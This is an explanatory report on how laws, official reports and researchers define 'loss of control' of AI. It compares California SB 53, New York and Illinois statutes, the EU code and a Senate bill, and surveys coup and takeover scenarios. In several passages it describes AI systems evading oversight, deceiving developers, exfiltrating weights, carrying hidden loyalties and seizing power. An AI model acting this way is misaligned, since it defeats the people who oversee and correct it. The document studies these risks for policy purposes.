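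The deletion falls outside the Report's definition under the 2025 wording because people easily regained control. It also falls outside the 2026 wording, because "extremely costly" describes regaining control, not the loss of the data. Stix and colleagues are therefore right about both examples under either edition.

The Report's new wording settles a question they had raised about the old one by covering cases in which recovery is possible but extremely difficult and costly. An agent that had spread through the largest cloud providers could therefore meet both the Report's definition and the code's, whereas in 2025 it arguably met only the code's.

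## How governments and legislatures use the term

California, New York and Illinois have put the term "loss of control" into statutes for AI developers, but none defines it, so a developer that must report a loss of control has to decide for itself what counts as one. The governments that gave the term international standing in 2023 did not define it either. A US Senate bill does define the term, but broadly enough to include a program that ignores an instruction about spelling.

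### The Bletchley Declaration and the UK discussion paper

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed a joint statement at the November 2023 summit. The UK government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The countries warned of risks from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", but did not use the phrase "loss of control".

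An issue of control is milder than a loss of control. A company whose model follows most but not all instructions has an issue of control, though few people would say it had lost control. The reference to human intent also ties the phrase to misalignment. The phrase would hardly cover a case in which AI systems ran a country's electricity grid exactly as their operators intended, until no engineer could take over.

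The stronger phrase was also used at the event. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries, 1 November* (2023) lists a discussion titled "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI". The Declaration does not explain the difference. A looser phrase may have been easier for so many governments to agree on, but this is a guess. The looser phrase also appears in recital 110 of the EU AI Act. The Declaration creates no legal duties. The countries resolved to cooperate and encouraged developers to be open about their plans to monitor and reduce harmful capabilities.

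The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written to inform the summit, has a section on loss of control that describes two ways it could happen. People may hand over important decisions to AI systems, often because the systems are cheaper or at least as effective, until taking the decisions back becomes difficult. AI systems may also seek to increase their own influence. The first can contribute to the second, since it is probably easier for a system to gain more control when people have already given it a great deal.

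The UK paper therefore gives passive loss of control equal standing, while the 2026 Report covers it only in a footnote. The UK paper's examples of AI systems that already do unexpected harm are ordinary, such as recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content. The paper argues that as an economy comes to depend on AI, the cost of reintroducing human control rises, and people may find the process hard to stop even when many can see it happening. However, the heading of this part refers to handing over control to *misaligned* systems, so it is unclear whether the obedient electricity grid would count.

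According to the paper, active loss of control requires a disposition to reduce human control and the capabilities to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from an unintended goal or from a person, such as someone who gives a system the objective of preserving itself. These requirements resemble the first two of the three conditions in the 2026 Report. The paper has a weaker counterpart to the third condition, an enabling environment. It says that loss of control would be a *catastrophic* risk only if AI systems had or gained some control over systems with significant impacts, such as military or financial ones. This implies that loss of control could occur without being catastrophic.

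The paper describes the catastrophic risk as hypothetical and hotly disputed, and the AI systems of 2023 as not capable enough to pose it. It does not define loss of control in a single sentence. It also has no official authority on the term's meaning, because the UK government says the paper does not represent government policy.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It covers *frontier models*, general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The act defines twelve terms, but "loss of control", "control" and "user" are not among them, according to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

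The idea of control first has legal effect in the definition of *catastrophic risk*. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

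The clause covers active loss of control but very little of the passive kind. The word "evading" suggests that the model does something to get away. If a city's engineers forget how to run the water supply because a model has run it for years, the model has not evaded anyone. The clause also requires a single incident, which excludes harm that builds up through many small events.

The phrase "developer or user" causes a different problem, because developers and users may want different things. Suppose a user tricks a model into writing malware that its developer forbids. The model is outside its developer's control because it is under its user's. Read literally, the clause could apply, although a court might well decide that the user, not the model, did the evading. The clause also covers only control by developers and users, so it would not apply to a model that helped both of them defy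 a regulator.

Some cases that look like loss of control fit the clause on unsupervised crime better. If a bank left a trading agent running unsupervised overnight and the agent stole from other banks, a regulator would not need to show that the agent had evaded anyone's control. The regulator would only need to show that the theft happened without meaningful oversight and that the potential losses exceeded $1 billion.

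SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, but it does not ban models that pose such risks. The framework must also cover models the developer uses only internally, including the risk that one of them circumvents oversight mechanisms. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, these developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

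The definition of a *critical safety incident*, which developers must report, has four parts. One is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". A single injury is enough, and it need not be serious. Property damage of any size does not count under this part.

Suppose a frontier model operating a hospital infusion pump ignores a nurse's order to stop. The nurse unplugs the pump, but the extra dose makes the patient ill for a day. Under the EU code's wording, the nurse had lost the ability to direct the model reliably. Under the Report's definition, nobody had lost control, because regaining it took a second. The model's developer would therefore have to report the case if the EU code's meaning applied, but not if the Report's did.

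The legislature could easily have settled which meaning it intended but did not, and the statute contains arguments for both. The low threshold favours the broader meaning, since legislators thinking only of AI systems that nobody could recall would have had little reason to count one minor injury. The findings at the start of the Act favour the narrower one, because they list loss of control beside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks as a catastrophic risk from malicious use or malfunction. The broader meaning is probably the better reading of the reporting clause, because the definition of a critical safety incident has a separate part for harm from catastrophic risks.

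The injury requirement also excludes some of the clearest cases of loss of control. If an agent copied itself across several cloud providers and they spent $500 million removing it, the incident might well meet the Report's definition, because regaining control would have been extremely costly. But if nobody was hurt, California would not require the developer to report it as a loss of control, and the damage would be too small to count as a catastrophic risk.

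The developer might still have to report the agent under the part of the definition that concerns deception, which does not require an injury. This part applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception, and it would not cover a model that switched off its monitoring openly or deceived only its users. The remaining part covers unauthorised access to model weights, or their unauthorised modification or removal, if this results in death or injury. It does not require a human to be responsible, so it might cover a model that copied out its own weights.

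Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This shorter deadline seems to leave a gap, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and a loss of control does not count as one until somebody has been hurt. If an agent were about to cut the power to a hospital, the 24-hour deadline would apply only if the case met another part of the definition, most likely the one on deception.

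Outsiders will find it hard to learn how companies interpret the term, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office will publish only anonymised and aggregated information, once a year from 2027. The statute requires a yearly review only of the definitions that determine which models and developers it applies to.

An earlier draft of the bill contained a more practical test of control, one that an engineer can check by attempting a shutdown. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to the bill would have required developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The legislature left this duty out of the final disclosure requirements.

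### New York and Illinois

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then replaced the text with one much closer to California's law. The original prohibited deployments that posed a risk of critical harm, according to the summary in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, relies on published frameworks, incident reports and registration. It also lowers penalties, cutting the maximum for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and enforcement will not begin until January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

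Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though the duty to publish a framework starts a year later, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

The clauses on evading control and on loss of control are identical in California, New York and Illinois, but they could still come to mean different things. In California, a company could argue for the narrow meaning because the legislature's findings list loss of control beside biological attacks. It could not make that argument from the text of the other two laws, because New York's findings mention catastrophic risks but not loss of control, and the Illinois act has no findings.

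The main differences are in the reporting rules.

| State | Deadline | When the time starts | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
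| Illinois | 72 hours | The developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) highlights the gap between reporting deadlines of 72 hours and 15 days. When the reporting period starts may matter as much. Suppose a company's logs show on a Monday that its model overrode a safety limit in a factory and injured a worker, and the company's lawyers take a week to conclude that this was a loss of control. In Illinois, the 72 hours would start on that Monday if the logs alone supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, so a report filed after the lawyers finished would be late. In California, the company could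 argue that it discovered the incident only when the lawyers finished. New York's law gives both starting points, joined by "or", and does not specify which prevails.

All three states keep the 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent danger, and the rule has the same gap in each. In New York and Illinois, every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones can be penalized for failing to do so. A start-up that had trained a frontier model on investors' money and had revenues below $500 million would therefore not be fined for failing to report.

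Illinois goes further than the other two in requiring large frontier developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the rules on frameworks and transparency. The auditor may see unredacted documents, so the audits could give someone outside the company a first detailed view of what the company treats as a model evading control. The audits do not cover incident reports.

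In New York and Illinois, the agencies that receive incident reports could propose a definition of loss of control, because they must recommend any updates to the law in their annual reports, starting in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A definition might also come from the federal government, since all three states let developers meet the reporting duty by following federal rules that a state agency has approved as equivalent or stricter. Illinois sets the strictest conditions. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the federal rules must match the state's on mitigation and independent audits as well as on incident reporting.

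### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

On the day that SB 53 became law, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill with a definition of its own. Their proposal in the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system does any one of seven things:

- It behaves contrary to its instructions or programming.
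- It deviates from rules that its designers or operators have set.
- It alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation.
- It operates beyond the scope that its designers or operators intended.
- It pursues goals that differ from the ones they intended.
- It subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms.
- It "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

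A translation program that writes "color" after its operator has asked for British spelling meets the first condition of the bill's definition. A language model that can play decent chess, though nobody planned it, arguably meets the fourth. Neither case involves harm, resistance or any difficulty in regaining control. The system does not have to be advanced, because the bill defines "an artificial intelligence system" as any model, program or tool in the field.

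Only the last item mentions harm. A lawyer might argue that the word "otherwise" limits every item to conduct that harms humanity. This would make the definition far more sensible, but it is a strained reading of seven alternatives joined by "or". It would also make the third and sixth items much less useful, because an evaluator would want to record that a system had disabled its shutdown mechanism even if it then did nothing harmful.

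Another problem with the definition is that the "designers or operators" it refers to may give conflicting orders. If a designer tells a chatbot to keep its instructions secret and an operator tells it to reveal them, the chatbot must disobey one of them, so whatever it does meets the definition of a loss-of-control scenario.

This breadth would cause fewer problems than in a reporting law, because the bill does not require anyone to report incidents. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy to collect data on how likely advanced AI systems are to cause "adverse AI incidents". Loss-of-control scenarios are one kind of adverse incident, and attempts count too. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials that may include code and model weights. A developer that refused could not deploy its system,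 and violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

The breadth would instead make the results harder to use. Almost every language model sometimes breaks an instruction, so the likelihood of a loss-of-control scenario would be close to 100% for all of them, and Congress could not use that figure to identify the dangerous models. The evaluators could avoid the problem by reporting the seven kinds of behaviour separately, which the bill would allow.

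Hawley and Blumenthal were concerned about much worse than disobedience, but they put those concerns in the list of the programme's tasks and left them out of the definition of loss of control. The programme would also help Congress judge whether AI systems could exceed human oversight or threaten humanity's existence, and would develop options for government action, including nationalisation.

### The wordings compared

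The table includes the International AI Safety Report and the EU code for comparison.

| Text | Who loses control | Harm required | Recoverability test | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Everyone | No | Yes, regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible | None |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | People in general | Not in the definition, though the AI Act limits which risks count | No | Voluntary, but helps companies to show compliance with binding duties |
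| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Not specified, and the term does not appear | No | No | Political statement |
| UK discussion paper, 2023 | People in general | No | No, though it describes control becoming harder to take back | None, and not government policy |
| California, New York and Illinois, catastrophic risk | The developer or the user | Risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage | No | Binding, from January 2027 in New York and Illinois |
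| California, New York and Illinois, critical safety incident | Not specified | Death or bodily injury | No | Binding, from January 2027 in New York and Illinois |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, as introduced in 2025 | Designers or operators | Only in the last of seven alternatives | No | None unless enacted |

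## Who has to lose control, and over what

The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers AI systems outside anyone's control, and California's law covers models that evade the control of their developer or user. Both concern control over an AI system. People may care more about control over outcomes, meaning whether a society can still get what it decides it wants, such as fair and prompt trials.

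Suppose a court uses an AI agent to schedule its hearings. The agent begins to ignore corrections, and nobody can stop it because the firm that ran it went bankrupt without handing over the passwords. The clerks return to a paper calendar, and the hearings go ahead. The court still controls its hearings, even though it has lost control of the agent.

Conversely, the same court could lose control of its work without anyone losing control of a model. Chin and colleagues give the example of a flood of fake evidence that people have generated with AI. Every model may have done exactly what its user asked, and every user could have stopped it. But if the judges cannot tell real documents from fake ones quickly enough, they can no longer decide cases properly.

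Chin and colleagues describe a milder experience of this kind at the payments company Klarna. Its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 people, and the company slowed its hiring. Service then got much worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive promised to hire people again. Klarna could have switched off the assistant at any time, but it had partly lost the ability to serve its customers well. It could recover because there were still people to hire.

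Chin and colleagues complain that writers often imply that losing control of AI systems leads to losing control of outcomes, without explaining how. In the court and Klarna cases, whether one leads to the other depends largely on whether people have another way to get what they want. For example, the scheduling agent would have been far more dangerous if nobody had remembered how to manage a calendar without it.

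### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin and colleagues define control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, where the goals are "not a foregone conclusion". Under this definition, nobody can be in control of travelling faster than light, because it is impossible, or of winning a fair lottery, because people can win but not reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise either, because it will happen whatever anyone does.

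The framework separates the *entity* that sets a goal from the *system* it uses to reach that goal. An entity can be a person, a company, a whole field of research or an AI whose behavior is sufficiently goal-directed. An entity must meet four requirements to be in control.

A coastal city that wants to keep its streets dry illustrates the four requirements for control. First, the city must be able to set that goal, and to replace it if rising seas make it unattainable and moving people inland becomes the better plan. Second, it needs a working *control loop*, in which it senses the water level, decides what to do, closes its flood gates and senses the water again. Third, it needs enough capacity to handle the disturbances that arise, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called *requisite variety*. Gates two metres high cannot hold back a three-metre surge, however well the loop works. Fourth,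 the people and systems that serve the city must have goals that fit its own. A contractor who earns a fee for every closure may shut the gates on calm days and wear out the motors.

An obedient AI system can undermine each of these requirements. A forecasting model with poor data may give the city false readings. Officials may adopt an AI-written flood plan without checking it against what residents want, and the city's stated goals may then slowly drift from its real ones. The failure of capacity is less obvious, since Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. If the gates are programmed to close only halfway to save electricity, the city has the capacity to stop the surge but will not use it.

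Chin and colleagues also express their account as a function, *f(g, s)*, which is "yes" if the goal *g* is plausible and the system *s* can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control of a particular goal if the function gives "yes" for at least one of its systems. It is in control generally if the function gives "yes" for every combination of goal and system that it adopts. One failure does not prove a lack of control, since even a reliable system sometimes fails.

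An entity can control a goal without controlling every smaller goal beneath it. If a delivery company's driver skids off the road, the company has lost control of one truck but can send another. If an earthquake stops most of its trucks, it has lost control of its deliveries. Chin and colleagues find a similar threshold in the sinking of the *Titanic*. The ship could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but not with five. Even with the ship lost, enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation would probably have brought the passengers to New York.

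Whether something is under control also depends on whose control is meant. A delivery driver who steals his load is fully in control of what he wants to do, but the company is not in control of its delivery. Deciding whether control has been lost therefore requires specifying who was supposed to have it and over which goal.

The account has a weakness in the cases that matter most for politics. If a dictator's subjects learn to want only what he permits, every goal they set is attainable and they reliably achieve it, so by the general test they are in control. Chin and colleagues could reply that the subjects have lost part of their ability to set goals, which is a failure of control under the framework. That is probably right, but someone would have to establish what the subjects would have wanted under a different ruler. A more practical difficulty is that Chin and colleagues leave the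 meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context and to whoever sets the goal, so a regulator would have to supply the thresholds.

### Systems safety and meaningful human control

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies an older account of control from safety engineering to AI. This account starts from what must not happen. A controller, which may be a person or a machine, has rules for making decisions and a model of the process it controls. It acts on the process and gets feedback through sensors. It must keep the process within limits called safety constraints, and it has lost control when the process goes outside them. Controllers usually form a hierarchy, with instructions going down and feedback coming up. For example, an engineer may supervise an AI model, a manager may supervise the engineer, and a regulator may supervise the company.

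Control can fail in such a hierarchy even when every part works as intended. For example, a bank might cap its trading agent's daily losses. The agent reports each loss accurately, and a manager stops it as soon as she sees that it has reached the cap. But her screen updates once an hour, and the agent can pass the cap in ten minutes. The bank loses control because the feedback is too slow, and it can fix this without making the agent more obedient.

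This is easier to apply than Chin and colleagues' framework, since an engineer can write down a limit and check whether the process has passed it. But it does not settle whose control matters. Analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent. The paper's examples include extinction, economic collapse and authoritarian control, but the method counts a seizure of power as a loss only if the analysts list it. One worked example is a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. If the agency listed missed threats but not the wrongful surveillance of citizens, it could conclude that it was in control, and many of those citizens would disagree. The paper also concentrates on simple structures and leaves systems without a single controller, which include societies, to future work.

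A third idea, *meaningful human control*, comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013. The word "meaningful" is there because an army could otherwise claim that a human controls a weapon when that person only presses a button when prompted by a screen. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, whom Chin and colleagues cite on effective oversight, proposed two conditions for such control. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for it.

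Nominal control also occurs outside the military. In May 2026 Starbucks in South Korea launched a promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people took as mockery of the country's democracy movement. Chin and colleagues report that, according to the company's investigation, a generative AI tool had produced the slogan. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed off without opening the attachments. Someone then reportedly added the slogan without sending it up for approval. People were involved at every stage but did not have meaningful control over what the company published.

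California's clause on cyberattacks and serious crimes uses a similar phrase, "meaningful human oversight" (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). A company could hardly claim such oversight if its employee approved the model's actions without reading them.

Meaningful control over a weapon differs from a society's control over its army. A general could use robots to arrest a parliament while carefully choosing every target and accepting responsibility for each attack. He would fully meet the second of the philosophers' conditions. Whether he met the first would depend on whether the relevant moral reasons include those of the people he is arresting.

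### Four cases

In each case below, somebody still controls the model, but it may be the wrong person. The table applies three of the official wordings to these cases.

| Case | "Anyone's control" (2026 Report) | "Humans" (EU code) | "Developer or user" (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal runs stolen weights | No loss of control | A loss only if the developer's loss is enough | Probably no loss |
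| A developer publishes a model's weights | No loss of control | A loss on a literal reading | No loss |
| A model is secretly loyal to its developer's leaders | No loss of control | Probably a loss | Arguably a loss, because users lose control |
| A state seizes a laboratory | No loss of control | A loss only if the developer's loss is enough | Probably no loss |

Under the 2026 Report's wording, control has not been lost if a thief, a user, an executive or a government can still direct the model. The EU wording is harder to apply because "humans" could mean people in general or only some of them. If a criminal runs stolen weights, the criminal can shut down that copy but the developer's staff cannot, so it counts as loss of control only if "humans" can mean some people. The code's list of sources of risk favours reading it as people in general, because the list concerns the model's own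 behaviour and does not include theft.

California's wording supports the same reading, because it requires the model itself to evade control. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill also lists unauthorised access to weights separately from loss of control, which would make little sense if every theft of weights were a loss of control.

When a model's weights are published, whether anyone has lost control depends on whether "a model" means one copy or all of them. Suppose a developer learns after publication that its model gives dangerous advice about mixing medicines. Each user can delete their own copy, but nobody can delete every copy. On a literal reading of the EU code, this is a loss of control, but under the Report's definition each copy is a system that its user still controls. The Californian clause does not apply, because the developer gave up control voluntarily and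 the model did not evade anyone. The case is different if people deliberately release an autonomous agent that nobody controls, because the agent may have no user who can stop it.

The secretly loyal model comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). In the scenario, the chief executive of an AI company has replaced most employees with AI systems that obey him. He tells them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models, which then builds it into later ones. No other human knows about the loyalty. The models might follow everyone's instructions for years, until an army has bought them and the executive's interests require them to disobey.

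The EU wording fits this case better than it fits theft. An army cannot *reliably* direct a model that will abandon its orders at the decisive moment, and deception is on the code's list. In California, a lawyer could argue that evading a user's control is enough, since the statute says "developer or user". Goodwin summarises the clause as evading developer control, and on that reading the case would be harder to argue. It would then matter whether the developer is the company or its chief executive. If the board and the engineers don't know about the loyalty, the model has evaded the company's control while obeying the chief executive.

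A state can seize a laboratory without changing how its model behaves. For the developer this resembles theft, and the definitions of loss of control mostly treat it the same way. California's law complicates this because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The exclusion would not cover an unlawful seizure or one by a foreign state, but the company and the government may disagree about whether a seizure was lawful.

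Applying Chin and colleagues' account would require more information about the seizure. Citizens may gain control over what the laboratory does if an elected government seizes it under a public law and answers to a parliament. If a military faction seizes it to stay in power, citizens have much less control than before. The developer loses control of the model in both cases, so a definition based only on the developer's control cannot distinguish them.

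### When a few people keep full control

Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could enable a small group, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy. They mean AI that is far more capable than the systems of 2025 and surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and cyber offence. They reason that even a dictator today needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can bring him down if enough of them refuse to cooperate. If AI systems that obey only him can do their jobs, he no longer needs their cooperation.

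Hidden loyalties are one way to reach that position. A head of state could also openly replace soldiers with robots that put his commands first, or a few executives and officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves. Plotters might not need a whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could prevent other forces from intervening. They argue that hidden loyalties are feasible, citing experiments with "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. These experiments show that a developer can train such a model, but not that its loyalty would survive the tests an army might run before buying the model.

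Davidson and colleagues also estimate how large an obedient AI workforce might be. They expect the largest AI company to have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI became as efficient as the brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies day and night. This is a poor forecast, because it depends heavily on the assumption about efficiency and the top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom. But even at the lowest figure, one person would have a workforce of a million that would not resign or talk to journalists.

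A small lead could also become a large one if economic growth keeps accelerating, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, with one a year ahead. While both economies double every year, the leader is twice as large. If growth accelerates until they quadruple every year, the leader becomes four times as large, even though it has done nothing better than its rival.

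For everyone outside the group, the result may be as bad as a takeover by AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Chile's 1973 military coup as a historical analogy for a sudden AI takeover, although humans carried out the coup. Six months earlier, President Salvador Allende's coalition had won 44% of the vote in congressional elections, up from 36% in 1970. That support gave him no way to stop the army, and the army's full control over its tanks was little help to his voters.

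An AI-enabled dictatorship might also last much longer than Chile's. Davidson and colleagues suggest that its leaders could use AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals indefinitely. For almost everyone alive, regaining control would then be extremely costly or impossible, as the 2026 Report's definition requires. But the case would not meet the full definition, because the dictator would control the AI.

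The usual reply is that a coup carried out with AI is a different risk and needs a different name. Davidson and colleagues largely agree, distinguishing coups from takeovers by misaligned AI. They argue that the risk of a coup exists whether or not developers solve alignment. If developers learn to make AI do what people intend, one person may use it to seize power. A robot that always obeys its commander will fire on a crowd if ordered to, even though it will not start a war on its own. Making AI more controllable can therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover while increasing the risk of a coup.

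The remedies differ as well. Davidson and colleagues want models that refuse to help with coups, security measures that even senior executives cannot bypass, and several independent groups with access to the most capable systems. The last could conflict with keeping models secure, because each additional group is another place from which someone could steal or misuse them. Davidson and colleagues seem to recognise such conflicts, since they advise governments to avoid a single centralised AI project "unless it's necessary to reduce other risks".

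Some sources discuss the two risks together. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes AI systems "or the humans controlling them" seizing government power, and treats both as dangers of the systems that companies use internally. A human coup attempt may also lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* at the forum LessWrong argued that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI and cannot easily use other people to keep it in check, which makes it much easier for a secretly misaligned AI to take power for itself. Davidson and colleagues similarly expect that a coup with deceptively misaligned AI might succeed only until the systems seized power from the plotters.

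The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is not entirely clear about what counts as loss of control. It includes a person's instruction to undermine human control among the possible causes. But if that person can still direct the system, someone still controls it, so the case meets the Report's own definition only if the system also escapes that person's control.

A separate name is probably better for most purposes, because a regulator needs to know whether to test a model's obedience or limit its owner's power. Secret loyalty is the hardest case to classify, since the model deceives almost everyone while obeying one person. If that person is the developer's chief executive, testing whether the developer can shut the model down would not reveal the problem, because the model would stop when the chief executive ordered it to.

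## From a single incident to humanity's future: the question of scale

People use the term loss of control for events of very different sizes. In the *incident-scale* meaning, a single AI system misbehaves, as when a shopping agent buys an item after its user asked it only to find the cheapest option. In the *civilisation-scale* meaning, humanity loses its ability to decide its own future. Incidents of the first kind already happen, but the second has never happened, so a claim such as "loss of control is becoming more common" is plausible only in the incident-scale sense.

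### Alarm and dismissal

Published counts of loss of control use the incident-scale meaning. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK's AI Security Institute funds, counted over 300 real-world incidents in July 2026, nearly twice June's figure. Both figures come from an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The incidents include systems that lied or ignored instructions as well as systems that attacked people's computers. The rise may partly reflect wider use of agents or more people posting about them.

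*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) also uses the phrase "loss of control incidents", and looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Common Dreams reported related research with the claim that chatbots are "increasingly going rogue". A reader who knows "loss of control" from warnings about extinction could easily assume that each of 300 incidents was a narrow escape.

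The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real failure because it was not a catastrophe. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, write that people in AI policy often see the risk as speculative and close to science fiction. Suppose an agent that dispatches ambulances ignores a stop command for an hour, and a patient waits too long. An official who associates loss of control with the end of human rule will say, correctly, that human rule has not ended, but may then see no reason to find out why the stop command failed.

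Alarm can also make people sceptical of the whole risk, and Stix and colleagues at Apollo worry that loose use of the term will do this by "crying wolf". If the news reports 300 losses of control in July and life goes on as before in August, readers may reasonably conclude that the term refers to nothing serious.

Even specialists struggle to distinguish the meanings. In *Engineering a Safer World*, a risk modeller who worked on the subject for the UK government in 2024 calls the term "slippery". *Signals in the Noise* credits the Observatory with documenting "hundreds of real-world incidents", but also says nobody has tested the paper's detection methods on real incidents "because none have been confirmed". The two statements are consistent if the Observatory's incidents are only precursors of loss of control, as the paper calls them elsewhere, although the Observatory's name suggests they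 are instances of it.

### Apollo's twelve scenarios

Stix and colleagues tried to find out which scale researchers have in mind by examining the scenarios in their published work. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and kept those that explained in detail, through a story or an argument, how an outcome could come about. They then kept the scenarios that could reasonably fit at least one of the four definitions in the EU code, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the 2025 International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. This left 40 scenarios, of which 12 described an outcome specifically enough to estimate its economic cost.

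For half of the 12 scenarios, the researchers matched the outcome to an existing cost estimate, and for the rest they made rough calculations. In one scenario, an AI security system locks administrators out of American hospitals, ports and banks. To estimate the cost, the researchers calculated what Hurricanes Sandy and Maria would have cost if each had struck the whole United States with the same force. The results were $1.28 trillion for Sandy and $25.4 trillion for Maria, so they used the midpoint of about $13.3 trillion. For human extinction, they averaged the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, with an older estimate of $600 trillion that values a life at $50,000.

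Apollo divides loss of control into three degrees. *Deviation* becomes *bounded* loss of control at a cost of about $1.4 billion, and *strict* loss of control begins at existential catastrophe. Eight of the scenarios are bounded, four are strict, and none is a deviation.

The lower boundary comes from the Department of Homeland Security's *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), a ranking of threats to the United States. The Department counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in economic losses. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation.

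To fit such different amounts on one graph, they convert dollars into a score:

score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

The log10 of a number is the power of 10 that equals it, so log10(1,000) is 3. One dollar scores 0, and every tenfold increase adds about 6.8 points. For the $1.4 billion threshold, log10(1.4 × 10^9) is about 9.15, and log10(5.5 × 10^14) is about 14.74. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.62, or a score of 62. An event costing $30 billion scores about 71, because 10.48 divided by 14.74 is 0.71. At $550 trillion the two logarithms are equal, so the score is 100.

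The scale makes events of very different sizes look close together. The threshold ($1.4 billion) and the top of the scale ($550 trillion) are only 38 points apart, although the second amount is almost 400,000 times the first. The table shows the formula's results for the researchers' estimates.

| Outcome | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An AI steals money to bribe its overseers | $3 billion | 64 |
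| An email assistant makes Americans more anxious | $6.32 billion a year | 66 |
| AI systems black out parts of the EU and US for three months | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| Military AI sets off a conflict between the US and China | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| A security AI paralyses American infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| An AI helps terrorists release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| People shut down an economy that AI has come to run | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
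| An AI releases a virus as deadly as the Black Death | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Humanity becomes extinct (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

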